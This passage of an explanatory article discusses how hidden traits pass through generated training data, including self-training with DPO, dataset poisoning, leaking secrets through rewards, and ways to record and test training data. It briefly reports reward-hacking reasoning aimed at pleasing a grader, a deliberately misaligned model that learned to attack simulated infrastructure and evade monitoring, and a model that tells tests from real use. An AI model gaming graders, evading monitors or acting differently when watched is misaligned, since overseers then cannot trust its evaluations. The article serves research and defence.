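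In most runs, the traits faded or stayed about the same. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with two more seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets kept traits steady, in some runs for at least 20 cycles, but did not strengthen them.

Roe and colleagues also ran the experiment with continued pretraining, in which the model trains on free-form documents instead of answers. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait grew in either experiment, the model's writing usually deteriorated. The most superstitious model wrote almost nothing but emojis associated with luck.

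The main exception was preference training with DPO when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. The training data marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. Superstitious optimism and a mystical tone often grew from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme, though the writing often stayed fairly coherent. This is not very surprising, because every cycle pushed the model further from the original. Real users might stop preferring these traits long before they became extreme.

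Restarting DPO from the original model mostly prevented the growth. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset, some traits still grew, but only until the second cycle.

These results may not apply to hidden traits, because the traits studied were visible in the training text. A hidden trait might fade faster, since a student model often acquires only part of its teacher's preference. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which political bias grew over generations of GPT-2, so the outcome may depend on the model and the trait.

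### Legitimate uses

Developers can use DPG and related methods to make a model better at a chosen task, such as answering math or history questions. But if suitable training text already exists, training on it directly may work better, as it did for Spanish. DPG makes more sense when no such text exists, for example when the goal is to change a property of the weights.

A developer who targets a benchmark also needs separate test questions. Otherwise, a higher score might only show that the generator has learned the benchmark's quirks.

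Using confidential documents as the target metric is risky, even if only the generated data is shared. In the UUID experiment, the rewards alone conveyed almost all of a secret string. A generator trained to lower a model's loss on private records could leak parts of them in the same way.

Dataset owners can plant secret prompts and responses in their data to show that a developer trained on it. This is still data poisoning without the developer's consent, but it should do little harm because no ordinary user would enter the secret prompts. A trained generator might hide such a secret in more readable text than the jumbled words in *Winter Soldier*, but this is untested.

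Auditors need models and datasets with known hidden properties to test their tools. Ye and colleagues released their datasets for this purpose and hope the datasets will lead to monitors that flag unsafe side effects before a model is released. A GPT-2 model with a QR code in its weights would be a useful addition, because existing tests of detection methods use properties that affect behavior.

Publishing such datasets also makes them available to attackers. The added danger is probably small, since most of the effects are weak and an attacker who controls the training can use openly harmful examples instead.

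### Reasons for concern and for calm

Fine-tuning is the strongest reason for concern because a supplier can control all the text a customer uses. A prompted teacher model can pass on a preference, even to unrelated models and despite filtering. A supplier whose own model has a hidden trait could unknowingly pass it to many customers at once. The accident at Anthropic also shows that a developer can test a model extensively and still release it before understanding the effects of part of its training.

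There are also good reasons not to be alarmed. The most precise results come from experiments on small models, with the exact target available and no ordinary data mixed in. The ordinary-looking datasets that Ye and colleagues show in their paper changed only a minority of a small model's answers. Someone who controls a customer's entire fine-tuning dataset could already do more damage with an ordinary backdoor. When models train on their predecessors' answers, even visible traits usually don't grow stronger.

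These two views differ mostly over conditions that nobody has tested, the most important being fine-tuning data mixed from many sources. If a harmful behavior survives when generated text makes up 1% of the data, any one of a developer's many suppliers could cause it. If it needs half the data, the danger is mostly limited to developers who rely on a single untrusted source. Phantom transfer results suggest that a general liking for something needs a substantial share of the data, while backdoor results suggest that a behavior activated by a trigger may not.

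The strength of the effects in large models matters too. A preference for academic careers in 10% of a small model's answers has little practical consequence, but the same rate of dishonesty in a widely used agent that negotiates contracts would be a serious problem.

### Recording and testing training data

If a hidden property appears, a developer can use a record of where the training data came from to identify which data to remove, though the record will not reveal the property itself. For generated text, the record should include the exact model that wrote it, any rewards used to train that model, the system prompt and the method for selecting examples.

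Anthropic discloses that it trained Opus 4.8 on web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. The company removed duplicates, filtered the data with classifiers and checked the sources.

Testing after each change to the data can catch problems that someone reading the data would miss. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.8 throughout post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It also used Opus 4.7 to summarize several hundred thousand records of the new model's behavior during reinforcement learning, and researchers read some of the results. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, the model's reasoning included guesses about what would please a grader, at odds with the purpose of the task.

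The training tasks also need checking. According to TechSpot, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production reinforcement-learning environments in an April review for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable loopholes. In a separate experiment, a deliberately misaligned model trained on 80 vulnerable environments learned to attack simulated infrastructure and evade monitoring.

A developer can test whether a dataset causes an effect by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. One comparison is not enough, because a third of the datasets that Ye and colleagues retested failed their stricter rule the second time. The tests should also cover behavior unrelated to the dataset's subject. Testing a smaller model needs less compute, but it may react differently from the full-size one.

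Outside testers can look for problems that the developer did not consider. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of Opus 4.8. The institute found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but the model could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers also need to monitor it after release.
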